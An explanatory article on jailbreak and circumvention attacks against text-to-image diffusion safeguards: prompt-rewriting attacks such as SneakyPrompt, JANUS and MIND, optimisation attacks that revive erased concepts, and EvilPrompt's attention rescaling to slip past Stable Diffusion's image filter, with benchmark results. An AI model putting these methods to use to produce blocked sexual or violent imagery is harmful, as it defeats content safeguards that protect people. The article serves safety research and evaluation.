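# Attacks on text-to-image diffusion models that act during denoising

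## How diffusion models make images and where safeguards act

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps, a process called denoising, using the prompt to guide each step. Many studies of safeguards and attacks use Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. The company published the model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so anyone can run or alter it on their own computer.

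Developers try to keep text-to-image diffusion models from producing sexual or violent images, or imitations of living artists' work. Their safeguards may check the prompt, change the model's weights, steer the denoising or check the finished image. Most attacks on these safeguards reword the prompt, but others leave it unchanged and interfere with the denoising.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It has a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

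The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, and the developers left it unchanged while they trained the rest of the model. These vectors, called the conditioning, steer each denoising step, and the model doesn't use the text again.

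The program also draws the starting noise, a random latent. A latent is a compressed representation of an image. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers, while its latent in Stable Diffusion takes 16,384, four for each cell of a 64 by 64 grid. Rombach and colleagues chose to work on latents because most of the information in a digital image describes detail that people barely perceive, and processing it at every step wastes computing power. Reusing a random seed normally reproduces the same starting noise.

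Next comes the denoising network, a U-Net, which shrinks the grid to capture the overall layout and then expands it again. Its inputs are the current latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the conditioning $c$. Its output, written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, is an estimate of the noise in the latent. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training method that made this work well: take a real image, mix in a known amount of random noise, let the network predict the noise, and adjust the weights to shrink the squared error. The mixture is

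$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $t$ grows. Near 1 the latent is almost clean; near 0 it is almost pure noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels.

Making a picture means running this in reverse. If the network predicts noise $\hat\epsilon$, rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the clean latent:

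$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The model does not jump straight to that estimate, which is poor in the early steps. It moves part of the way. The update rule from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, a method usually shortened to DDIM, is

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

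The first term is the estimated clean latent. The second adds back some of the predicted noise to bring the latent to the next, slightly lower noise level. The third adds fresh random noise $\epsilon_t$ with strength $\sigma_t$.

Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0, with $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.6$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}=0.8$. At the next noise level these coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6, and $\sigma_t$ is zero. (Real steps are much smaller.) If the network predicts noise of 0.5, the clean estimate is $(1.0-0.8\times0.5)/0.6=1.0$ and the next value is $0.8\times1.0+0.6\times0.5=1.1$. If it predicts 0.8, the clean estimate is 0.6 and the next value is 0.96. The following step then starts from 0.96 instead of 1.1, so a change in one prediction affects all the later ones.

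When $\sigma_t$ is zero throughout, as in DDIM, no randomness is added after the start, so for a given model and prompt the starting latent alone determines the picture, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) explains. Song and colleagues also used DDIM to skip most of the noise levels, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster, and 50 steps is now common. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in one pass, producing the picture of a parachute over a lake.

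In practice the prediction $\hat\epsilon$ is a blend of two. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict noise both with and without conditioning, by discarding the conditioning at random for some training examples (CompVis did this for 10% of them in later versions of Stable Diffusion). At each step the model computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

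$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big)$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale, and the sample code on the CompVis model card sets it to 7.5. If the model predicts 0.4 for some number without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the blend is $0.4+7.5\times0.1=1.15$. A higher scale gives pictures that match the prompt more closely but vary less from one another, a trade-off that *Generative Models* (2026) also describes. Guidance also multiplies any disturbance of the prompt-conditioned prediction by the same 7.5, which matters for attacks.

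### How a word reaches a region of the picture

The conditioning enters the denoising network through cross-attention, the operation by which each region of the latent takes in information from each word. *Empty SPACE* (2026) still counts it as a fundamental building block of many state-of-the-art text-to-image models. In a cross-attention layer every region produces a query vector, and every token produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer computes

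$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=MV$$

where the rows of $Q$ are the queries, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results for one region are positive and add up to 1. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is an attention weight: the number that says how strongly region $i$ draws on word $j$. The layer gets the keys and values by multiplying the text vectors by two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which several erasure methods edit.

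Take one region in the sky, where the canopy will be, and give it the query (2, 0, 1, 0), so that $d=4$ and $\sqrt d=2$. The values have two numbers each. Let the first stand for "looks like canopy" and the second for "looks like water". (Real vectors have many more numbers, and no single one has so tidy a meaning.)

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
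| parachute | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| over | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| lake | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |

The output is the weighted sum of the values, (6.74, 2.54), which is mostly canopy with a little water. The network adds this to its existing representation of the region and then predicts the noise. It repeats the calculation for every region at every denoising step, in several layers and in parallel sets called heads.

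Halving the weight of "parachute" while leaving the other weights unchanged changes the output to (3.42, 2.54). Doubling the original weight gives (13.39, 2.54). With a weight of zero, the canopy almost vanishes, even though the word is still in the prompt.

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to let users make ordinary edits. In the paper's example, the prompt is "a fluffy red ball", and multiplying the weight of "fluffy" by a chosen factor makes the ball more or less fluffy. According to *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Prompt-to-Prompt can also control whether an object appears in the picture by reweighting the object's word.

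Prompt-to-Prompt multiplies the weights after the softmax, so they no longer add up to 1 and the other words' weights stay the same. Changing one word's score before the softmax changes every weight. If the scaled score of "parachute" falls from 2 to 0, the weights become 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576, and the output is (2.33, 5.97). Much of the weight that "parachute" lost goes to "lake", and the region fills with water.

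Hertz and colleagues also showed how much a picture's layout depends on these weights. They generated a picture of a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake. Even with the same random seed, the new pictures had a completely different structure. When they reused the attention weights from the lemon cake, the composition stayed the same and only the cake changed. Reusing the weights at every step could even override the new prompt. When they changed the prompt from a bicycle to a car, the model still produced a bicycle. They found that the early steps settle the composition. An intervention in the first few steps can therefore change what the picture contains, while the last steps mostly settle detail.

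### Where the safeguards sit

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion on filtered images for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours and reduced nudity in the model's output but did not eliminate it. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts and found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of about 48%. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted body parts instead of images and found 646 for version 1.4 and 485 for version 2.1, a drop of about 25%. Such figures depend heavily on the model version, the detector and what researchers count.

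The first safeguard is the prompt filter, which checks the user's text before it reaches the encoder and rejects unsafe requests. OpenAI's DALL·E had one in 2022. Prompt attacks naturally target this filter because they produce only text. The next safeguard, concept erasure, changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. Other safeguards, such as Safe Latent Diffusion and AEGIS, act during denoising. Safe Latent Diffusion uses the guidance formula to push the latent away from unwanted content. The image filter comes last and checks the finished picture.

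The image filter that ships with Stable Diffusion had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its logic from the source code of version 1.4. The filter uses CLIP's image encoder to turn the finished picture into a vector. It compares this vector with 17 fixed vectors, each representing a forbidden concept, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Each concept has its own threshold, and if any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image. When the picture is close to any of three further "special care" vectors, the filter lowers the thresholds for all 17 concepts.

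The developers published these vectors without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP's text encoder and looking for matches. They matched 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two nearly exactly. They later learned of a plain list in a repository of the dataset group LAION, which confirmed the result. All 17 concepts concern nudity and sexual content, and none covers violence or gore. The three special care concepts all stand for depictions of children.

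The filter has no violent concepts to compare images with, so a violent picture that passes it is not evidence of a successful attack. Only results for sexual content show whether an attack defeated the filter. The filter also blocks images it should allow, because it measures only closeness in CLIP's representation. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but it blocked none when the same prompt named Joe Biden.

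The filter is separate code that runs after the decoder, so anyone who has the program can switch it off. This weakness is why researchers turned to erasure, which leaves no separate component to remove.

### The erasure methods

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) separates fine-tuning methods, which train the model further, from closed-form methods, which calculate the new weights directly from an equation.

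ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, belongs to the fine-tuning group. It uses the guidance formula with the sign reversed. A frozen copy of the model predicts the noise with and without the concept, say Van Gogh's style, and the copy under training learns to respond to "Van Gogh" with a prediction that points away from the style. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and hardly touches other painters. ESD-u changes all the other weights in the denoising network, and it removes traces of the style from other artists' pictures too, whether or not the prompt mentions Van Gogh. (The UCE paper, discussed next, describes ESD-u the other way round; the original definition is the one to follow.)

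UCE (Unified Concept Editing), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, is a closed-form method that edits only $W_K$ and $W_V$. It finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

where $E$ holds the text vectors of concepts to erase and $P$ those to preserve. The first sum makes "Van Gogh" ($c_i$) yield the keys and values that a harmless substitute such as "art" ($c_i^{*}$) used to yield. The second keeps everything in $P$ as it was. The edit takes less than a minute, and its developers could erase about 100 artists at once before the pictures deteriorated. What UCE changes is the translation from words into keys and values. The rest of the network, including whatever it learned about swirling skies and thick brushstrokes, stays as it was.

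RECE (Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure), the method of Gong and colleagues, addresses that weakness. After a UCE edit, it calculates a text vector that makes the edited matrices behave as they did for "Van Gogh" before the edit, erases that vector as well, and repeats. The calculation takes about three seconds. The existence of such vectors shows that a model edited to block a name can still produce the concept from another input.

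Five more erasure methods recur in the literature. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept, making the model less likely to produce it. Task Vector first trains the denoising network to be better at the concept, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model to resist them while preserving its other abilities. AdvUnlearn also uses adversarial prompts in its erasure training, and mainly changes the text encoder. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE trains a small add-on set of weights for each concept and merges the sets in closed form, for up to 100 concepts.

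Nearly all of these safeguards appear to work with ordinary prompts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE, gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO on ten objects and three art styles. When they simply prompted for the erased concept, a classifier recognised it in at most 4.4% of the images. The methods differed considerably in how well they preserved unrelated concepts, which the classifier still recognised 75.0% of the time after UCE, but only 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO.

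Lu and colleagues brought back concepts that ESD and other methods had erased, in some tests without searching for a cleverer prompt. Their results contradict the 2023 ESD paper's claim that its method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

### What a denoising-time attack changes

A denoising-time attack changes attention, conditioning, latents or noise while the model is making the image. The update rule shows where each of these enters.

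Altering the attention weights changes how much each word influences each region of the image, and so changes the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$, while the prompt stays the same. Altering the conditioning also changes $\hat\epsilon$. Here the attacker replaces the text encoder's vectors with others, including vectors that no sequence of words would produce. An attacker can also alter the latent $z_t$ between two steps. Lu and colleagues started an image with an unedited model, then passed the partly denoised latent to an erased model to finish. Finally, an attacker can choose the starting noise instead of drawing it at random, or add noise during denoising beyond the $\sigma_t\epsilon_t$ term.

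A prompt filter cannot detect any of these changes because it checks only the text. An image filter still checks the finished picture, so an attack on a system with such a filter has to produce a picture that falls below the filter's thresholds. Concept erasure is vulnerable when it has removed the link between a word and a concept but left the concept in the weights. Researchers use the same interventions to test whether this has happened, and an intervention used this way is called a probe.

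## Attacks that change only the prompt

A prompt attack changes only the text, which the attacker enters like any other user, and the model then denoises as usual. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as successful if the new prompt gets past the safeguard and the picture resembles what the blocked prompt would have produced. These conditions conflict because removing enough of the prompt's meaning to get past the filter can leave too little to steer the model.

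### Replacing words and rewriting prompts

Yang and colleagues' SneakyPrompt replaces the words that trigger the filter with other strings, often meaningless ones, and sends the result to the target. If the target refuses, it tries another string, and if the target returns a picture, it measures how well the picture matches the original request. A reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns from rewards) uses both signals to choose the next replacement. This can work because a made-up word that appears on no blocklist may still lie close to "cat" in the text encoder's representation. As a harmless demonstration, Yang and colleagues added a filter that blocked cats and dogs to DALL·E 2 and used SneakyPrompt to get pictures of both.

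The attacker needs to send prompts, see the resulting pictures or refusals, and run a text encoder locally. This encoder can differ from the target's if the two are similar enough. The number of queries matters because they cost money and can attract attention. In The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *SneakyPrompt revealing the vulnerabilities of text to image AI* (2023), Yang put the number at about 20 per prompt, whereas earlier optimisation methods could need thousands. An attacker can reuse a prompt that worked, but it may then fail because the model starts from different noise. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) notes that meaningless strings look unnatural, which makes them easier to detect.

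*Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) avoids odd strings by using a language model to rewrite prompts. The language model identifies words likely to trigger a filter and replaces each with an ordinary phrase for something that looks similar but means something else. The method requires no information from the target and no queries to it. It takes about 5.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 278 seconds for SneakyPrompt in the same tests.

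Huang and colleagues reported success rates from 72% on DALL·E 3 to 100% on Stable Diffusion XL and Tencent's Hunyuan. They counted a prompt as successful if it got past the detector, and scored the picture's resemblance to the original request separately. A rewritten prompt could therefore count as a success even if its meaning had changed and it produced a picture of something else. They also tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, could recognise the requests in 1,000 prompts before and after rewriting. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten ones.

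*Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptTune, which also rewrites whole prompts. Its basic version uses an off-the-shelf language model and needs no access to the target. The other two versions train that language model on the target's responses. For each of 66,000 prompts, the language model generates two candidates, the attacker runs both on the target, and a CLIP-based score is used to pick the one whose image better matches the original request. This takes about 132,000 queries, but after training, the attacker can rewrite new prompts without querying the target again.

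Depending on the test set, 70% to 91% of the basic version's prompts got past a keyword filter, but only 23% to 29% got past a filter that classifies the meaning of the text. Jiang and colleagues also tried it on a model from which MACE had erased concepts. On all three test sets, pictures made from the rewritten prompts matched the original requests slightly less well than pictures made from the original prompts, so rewriting did not bring back what MACE had removed.

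JANUS, from Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, searches over a whole distribution of prompts instead of refining one. Suppose a filter blocks parachutes. JANUS would take two versions of the request, one for a parachute over a lake and one with the blocked word removed, and build a probability distribution of similar wordings around each. It then draws prompts from the mixture

$$p_\alpha=\alpha N_t+(1-\alpha)N_c$$

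where $N_t$ is the distribution around the full request, $N_c$ is the one around the cleaned request, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A blocked prompt earns nothing, and one that gets through earns more the more strongly a detector recognises the forbidden content in the picture. JANUS adjusts $\alpha$ to raise the expected reward. From the target it needs only pictures and refusals.

When Zheng and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ instead, the two conditions for success conflicted. Prompts at low values tended to pass the filters but gave milder pictures, while at $\alpha=1$ the text filter caught many more prompts.

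Zheng and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 43.15% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, against 25.30% for the best earlier method. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of eight pictures succeeded; with one picture per prompt, the rate was 12.40%. On two commercial services, the rate with eight pictures was 2.59% (Midjourney) and 3.39% (DALL·E 3). The DALL·E 3 figure may be too high, because the paper defines the rate as the share of prompts that pass the text filter times the share of those that then succeed at the image filter, and its numbers for these multiply to about 1.6%.

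### Attacks that look inside the model to choose words

Three well-known attacks use a model's noise predictions or text vectors only to choose the words of a prompt. This use makes them easy to mistake for attacks that act during denoising.

P4D, short for Prompting4Debugging, compares two models. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, give an unprotected model an ordinary prompt, such as one for a tench (a freshwater fish), and look for a different prompt that makes the safeguarded model predict the same noise. In symbols, they minimise

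$$\|\epsilon_{\text{open}}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{safe}}(z_t,t,c')\|^2$$

where $c$ is the conditioning from the ordinary prompt and $c'$ comes from the prompt they are looking for. If the predictions agree at every noise level, the pictures should agree too. The search adjusts continuous vectors, but P4D replaces each vector with that of the nearest real token, so it ends with text. It needs the weights of both models.

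UnlearnDiffAtk, from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, does without the second model. It starts from a picture of a tench, which may come from the internet, mixes in known noise $\epsilon$, and looks for a few extra words that help the erased model predict that noise. It minimises the average of

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z_t,t,c')\|^2$$

over noise levels and random draws of noise. This is the squared error from ordinary diffusion training, except that the weights stay fixed and the words change. A low error means that the erased model "expects" a tench when it reads those words. The attacker then puts them in front of the original prompt.

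Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on erased models, using 50 prompts per concept. The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier ranked the erased concept first.

| Erased concept | Erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 62% | 98% | 94% |
| Parachute | ESD | 4% | 48% | 54% |
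| Tench | ESD | 2% | 28% | 36% |

With 50 prompts, a two-point gap is one picture, so the two attacks are about equally strong on Van Gogh's style after ESD. The rates also include pictures that needed no attack. UCE's 98% and 94%, which look like the worst failures in the table, each include 62 points that ordinary prompts produced. That 62% baseline is far above the 4.4% maximum that Lu and colleagues found across their erased models, probably because the prompts and classifier differed. UnlearnDiffAtk has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 31 minutes per prompt for objects, against 44 for P4D.

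Ring-A-Bell needs a text encoder but no access to the target's denoising network. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, searches for a prompt that avoids flagged words while its text vector stays close to the original prompt's. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) includes sample pictures of Van Gogh's style returning in models from which ESD and two other methods had erased it, but doesn't report how often it returned.

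All three attacks produce a string of text that anyone can paste into an unaltered copy of the model. The model then computes its attention weights, latents and noise predictions from that text as usual. If P4D skipped its last step and fed the continuous vectors directly to the denoising network, it would change the conditioning and therefore be a denoising-time attack.

The text also has to pass any prompt filter. Zhang and colleagues attacked the erased models directly, so their success rates measure the weakness of the erasure, not of a complete service. Optimisers often pick gibberish, which a filter can look for. One measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it was about 34,000 for Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 185 for their own.

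### Hidden meaning or deeper access

An attacker needs only a text box to deliver a prompt attack, even if finding the prompt required full access to the model's weights. Prompt attacks therefore threaten services that companies run on their own servers, and a successful prompt is easy to share. However, the attacker can influence the model only through text, which a filter can read.

In a denoising-time attack, the prompt can be harmless because the attacker introduces the concept elsewhere. But the attacker needs access to the process that turns the text into an image, which an ordinary text box doesn't provide.

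### How often prompt attacks succeed

Most of the success rates given so far come from the attacks' inventors, who chose their own test prompts, filters and definitions of success. The benchmark *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng et al., ICCV 2025) put several attacks through the same test and had people check the results.

Human annotators relabelled 8,797 prompts that earlier collections had marked as harmful, and judged 36.8% of them safe or irrelevant. One of these collections was I2P, the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues had used to test ESD. Relabelling reduced the share of I2P prompts classed as sexual content from 17.7% to 2.6%. Rates measured on I2P therefore depend a good deal on which prompts a study selects.

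Jin and colleagues then compared twelve prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 from an earlier attack called MMA-Diffusion. A simple word list caught 15.6% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4o caught 90.8% but also flagged 54.8% of the harmless ones, which would make it useless in practice. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, had the best overall accuracy, catching 76.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 6.7% of the harmless ones. It also caught 97.1% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, but only 84.1% after the researchers removed words not found in a dictionary. This fits the view that nonsense words make attacks easier to detect.

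Image filters varied even more. On a set of 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless images, GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 4.0% of the harmful images. The paper lists Stable Diffusion's built-in filter among those it compares, but the main results don't include it.

To test the attacks, Jin and colleagues used 400 prompts and seven models, with GPT-4o-mini filtering prompts and a CLIP-based detector filtering images. They tested three attacks already described and two others. MMA-Diffusion uses a text encoder's gradients to choose words, and DACA uses a language model to split a request into harmless-looking descriptions of its parts. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results across the seven models.

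| Attack | Passed both filters | Harmful according to human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4.00–5.00% |
| Perception-guided Jailbreak | 49.75–52.25% | 1.25–5.50% |
| DACA | 54.00–58.50% | 4.25–8.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50–0.75% | 0–0.50% |

When people checked the images, no attack had a success rate above 8.25% on any model, and the highest rate on FLUX.1-dev, one of the newer models, was 8.00%. Perception-guided Jailbreak and DACA passed the filters about half the time, but most of the images that passed contained nothing to block. This largely explains the 72% to 100% success rates that Huang and colleagues reported, because they counted prompts that got past the detector as successes.

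The present limit is higher than 8%. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Yang) tested an attack called MIND on three commercial models. MIND also uses only queries, but it uses more information from each failure. It distinguishes between written refusals, blocked pictures, and pictures that the model has made harmless without saying so. From this it estimates which safeguard is responsible, and a language model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

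On 95 prompts for sexual content, MIND succeeded 91.58% of the time on Alibaba's Wan-2.5, 86.32% on ByteDance's Seedream-5.0 and 70.52% on Google's Gemini-3-pro. An automatic detector determined what counted as success, with no human check. When the picture also had to match the original request, the rates fell to 81.05%, 72.63% and 57.89%. SneakyPrompt, an older attack, reached only 9.47%, 2.11% and 1.05% with the same detector and without the matching requirement, so a lenient detector can't account for all of MIND's advantage over older attacks.

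MIND succeeded less often against concept erasure than against filters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it bypassed each of the individual text and image filters in the sexual-content tests, including the built-in image filter, at least 80% of the time. Its success rate was 36.84% against ESD, which changes the model's weights so that they no longer connect the word to the concept.

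## Rescaling attention against Stable Diffusion's image filter

EvilPrompt is an attack on Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter. It leaves the prompt unchanged and lowers the attention weights of certain words while the model generates the image. *Unveiling the Risk of Unsafe Image Generation in Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 97.7% on 1,000 prompts. It doesn't report how many of these prompts would have got past the filter without the attack, but other studies of the same model suggest that most would have.

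### How the attack works

EvilPrompt tries to bring the finished picture's similarity to each of the image filter's 17 sexual concepts below the threshold. During denoising, it lowers the attention weights of selected harmful words so that they influence the picture less, until the filter no longer flags the picture. The attacker needs access to the running model but doesn't retrain it. Prompt-to-Prompt uses the same kind of rescaling for ordinary image edits.

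Suppose a filter blocks parachutes and the prompt asks for a parachute over a lake. In the earlier calculation, the output for one region was (6.74, 2.54), where the first number represents canopy and the second water. Suppose also that these two numbers describe the whole picture and that the filter compares them with a pure parachute, (1, 0). The real filter uses vectors with hundreds of numbers. The cosine similarity is 6.74 divided by the vector's length, 7.20, which is 0.94. Halving the weight of "parachute" gives (3.42, 2.54) and a similarity of 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, the filter blocks the first picture and passes the second, which has about half as much canopy.

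The attack succeeds only if people would still see a parachute in the second picture. This is possible, because the real filter passes some pictures that people would call explicit. Rando and colleagues found that adding unrelated detail to a prompt weakens the filter, since the extra objects move the picture's vector away from the forbidden concept. With one such prompt, explicit pictures got past the filter about half the time. EvilPrompt could plausibly exploit the same weakness by making the forbidden content less prominent. But the pictures in Rando and colleagues' test got past the filter without any change to the attention weights.

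The prompt steers the model towards prohibited content, and the attack scales down attention to the prohibited part. Zhuang and colleagues instead describe the attack as steering the model towards that content.

### Tests and results

Zhuang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with its built-in filter. They took 500 prompts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, and 500 from Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts. The 4chan prompts are short and abusive, while the Lexica prompts are about twice as long and more descriptive. Both sets cover sexual, violent, disturbing, discriminatory and political content.

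The model made four pictures for each prompt, using different random seeds. The attack succeeded if the filter let at least one through, even if that picture was harmless or didn't resemble what the prompt asked for. Jin and colleagues call a success rate measured this way a bypass rate. In their benchmark, an attack succeeds only if a detector also judges the picture harmful, and they report separately how often people agree. The gap between DACA's two rates showed that this distinction matters a lot.

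The table shows EvilPrompt's bypass rates and two of the human ratings that Zhuang and colleagues collected. Each pair of ratings lists 4chan first and Lexica second.

| Category | Passed, 4chan | Passed, Lexica | Similarity to prompt (1–10) | Maliciousness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 90% | 91% | 8.35 / 7.70 | 6.64 / 6.66 |
| Violent | 99% | 100% | 7.45 / 7.30 | 8.58 / 8.48 |
| Disturbing | 100% | 100% | 7.42 / 7.33 | 6.71 / 6.24 |
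| Discriminatory | 99% | 99% | 8.16 / 8.61 | 7.68 / 7.30 |
| Political | 99% | 100% | 7.98 / 7.69 | 7.16 / 7.32 |
| Overall | 97.4% | 98.0% | | |

The overall rates are simple averages of the five category rates, which suggests that each category has 100 prompts. At that size, a measured rate of 90% in one category is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 94%.

Five graduate students in computer science rated 200 pictures. Zhuang and colleagues drew 20 prompts at random from each category of each set. For each prompt, they showed the raters the passing picture that matched it best according to InstructBLIP, a model that can compare pictures with text. Average realism ranged from 6.54 to 7.79. InstructBLIP's scores run from 0 to 1, and Zhuang and colleagues again kept only the best passing picture for each prompt. The average scores were above 0.75 in every category according to the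 abstract, but above 0.7 according to the results section.

So at least some of the pictures that passed the filter were recognisable and harmful. It is unclear how much of this is due to the attack, because the raters saw no pictures from the unaltered model. The raters also had to compare each picture with its prompt, and reading an abusive prompt may have made a mild picture seem more malicious.

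### What passes the filter without the attack

Zhuang and colleagues' procedure begins with the selected words at their normal strength. If a picture passes the filter at this point, the prompt counts as a success, although the attack has changed nothing. The 97.7% success rate therefore includes prompts that would have passed without the attack, and the paper doesn't report how many.

The filter checks only for sexual content, so it had little to block in four of the five categories. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured the filter's effect on Stable Diffusion v1.4 without any attack in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, using the I2P prompts and counting unsafe pictures with automatic detectors.

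| I2P category | Unsafe pictures, no filter | Unsafe pictures, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% |

The filter removed about two thirds of the unsafe pictures generated from sexual prompts, but only an eighth of those generated from violent prompts. Some of the violent pictures it removed may also have contained nudity.

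Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different Zhang from the one behind UnlearnDiffAtk) found a sharper version of this pattern with *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of prompts chosen because they reliably produce harmful pictures. Their tests included another image filter aimed at sexual content. They made two pictures per prompt and counted the prompts that gave at least one harmful picture. The filter cut this share from 97.6% to 17.2% for explicit pornography, but only from 84.6% to 81.6% for weapons and conflict, and from 91.4% to 91.2% for political figures.

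EvilPrompt's rates of 99% and 100% in the non-sexual categories are therefore about what we would expect without an attack. Zhuang and colleagues noticed that these rates were higher than those for sexual content, and concluded that the filter is "more strongly calibrated" towards pornography. But they also took the high rates as evidence that the attack works across a broad range of harmful content, even though they cite Rando and colleagues' 2022 analysis of what the filter covers. Without the four non-sexual categories, EvilPrompt's overall rate falls from 97.7% to 90.5%.

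Even 90.5% is hard to interpret, because four attempts make success much easier. If every picture has the same independent chance $q$ of passing, the chance that at least one of four passes is

$$1-(1-q)^4$$

and a $q$ of only 44% is enough to reach 90%. Meng and colleagues found that the filter removed 53.5% of the nudity from pictures made with a set of sexual prompts called NSFW-200, leaving 46.5%. Taking 46.5% as $q$ gives 91.8%, slightly more than EvilPrompt achieved. On a second set of prompts, the filter removed 72.9% of the nudity, and the same calculation gives 71.8%.

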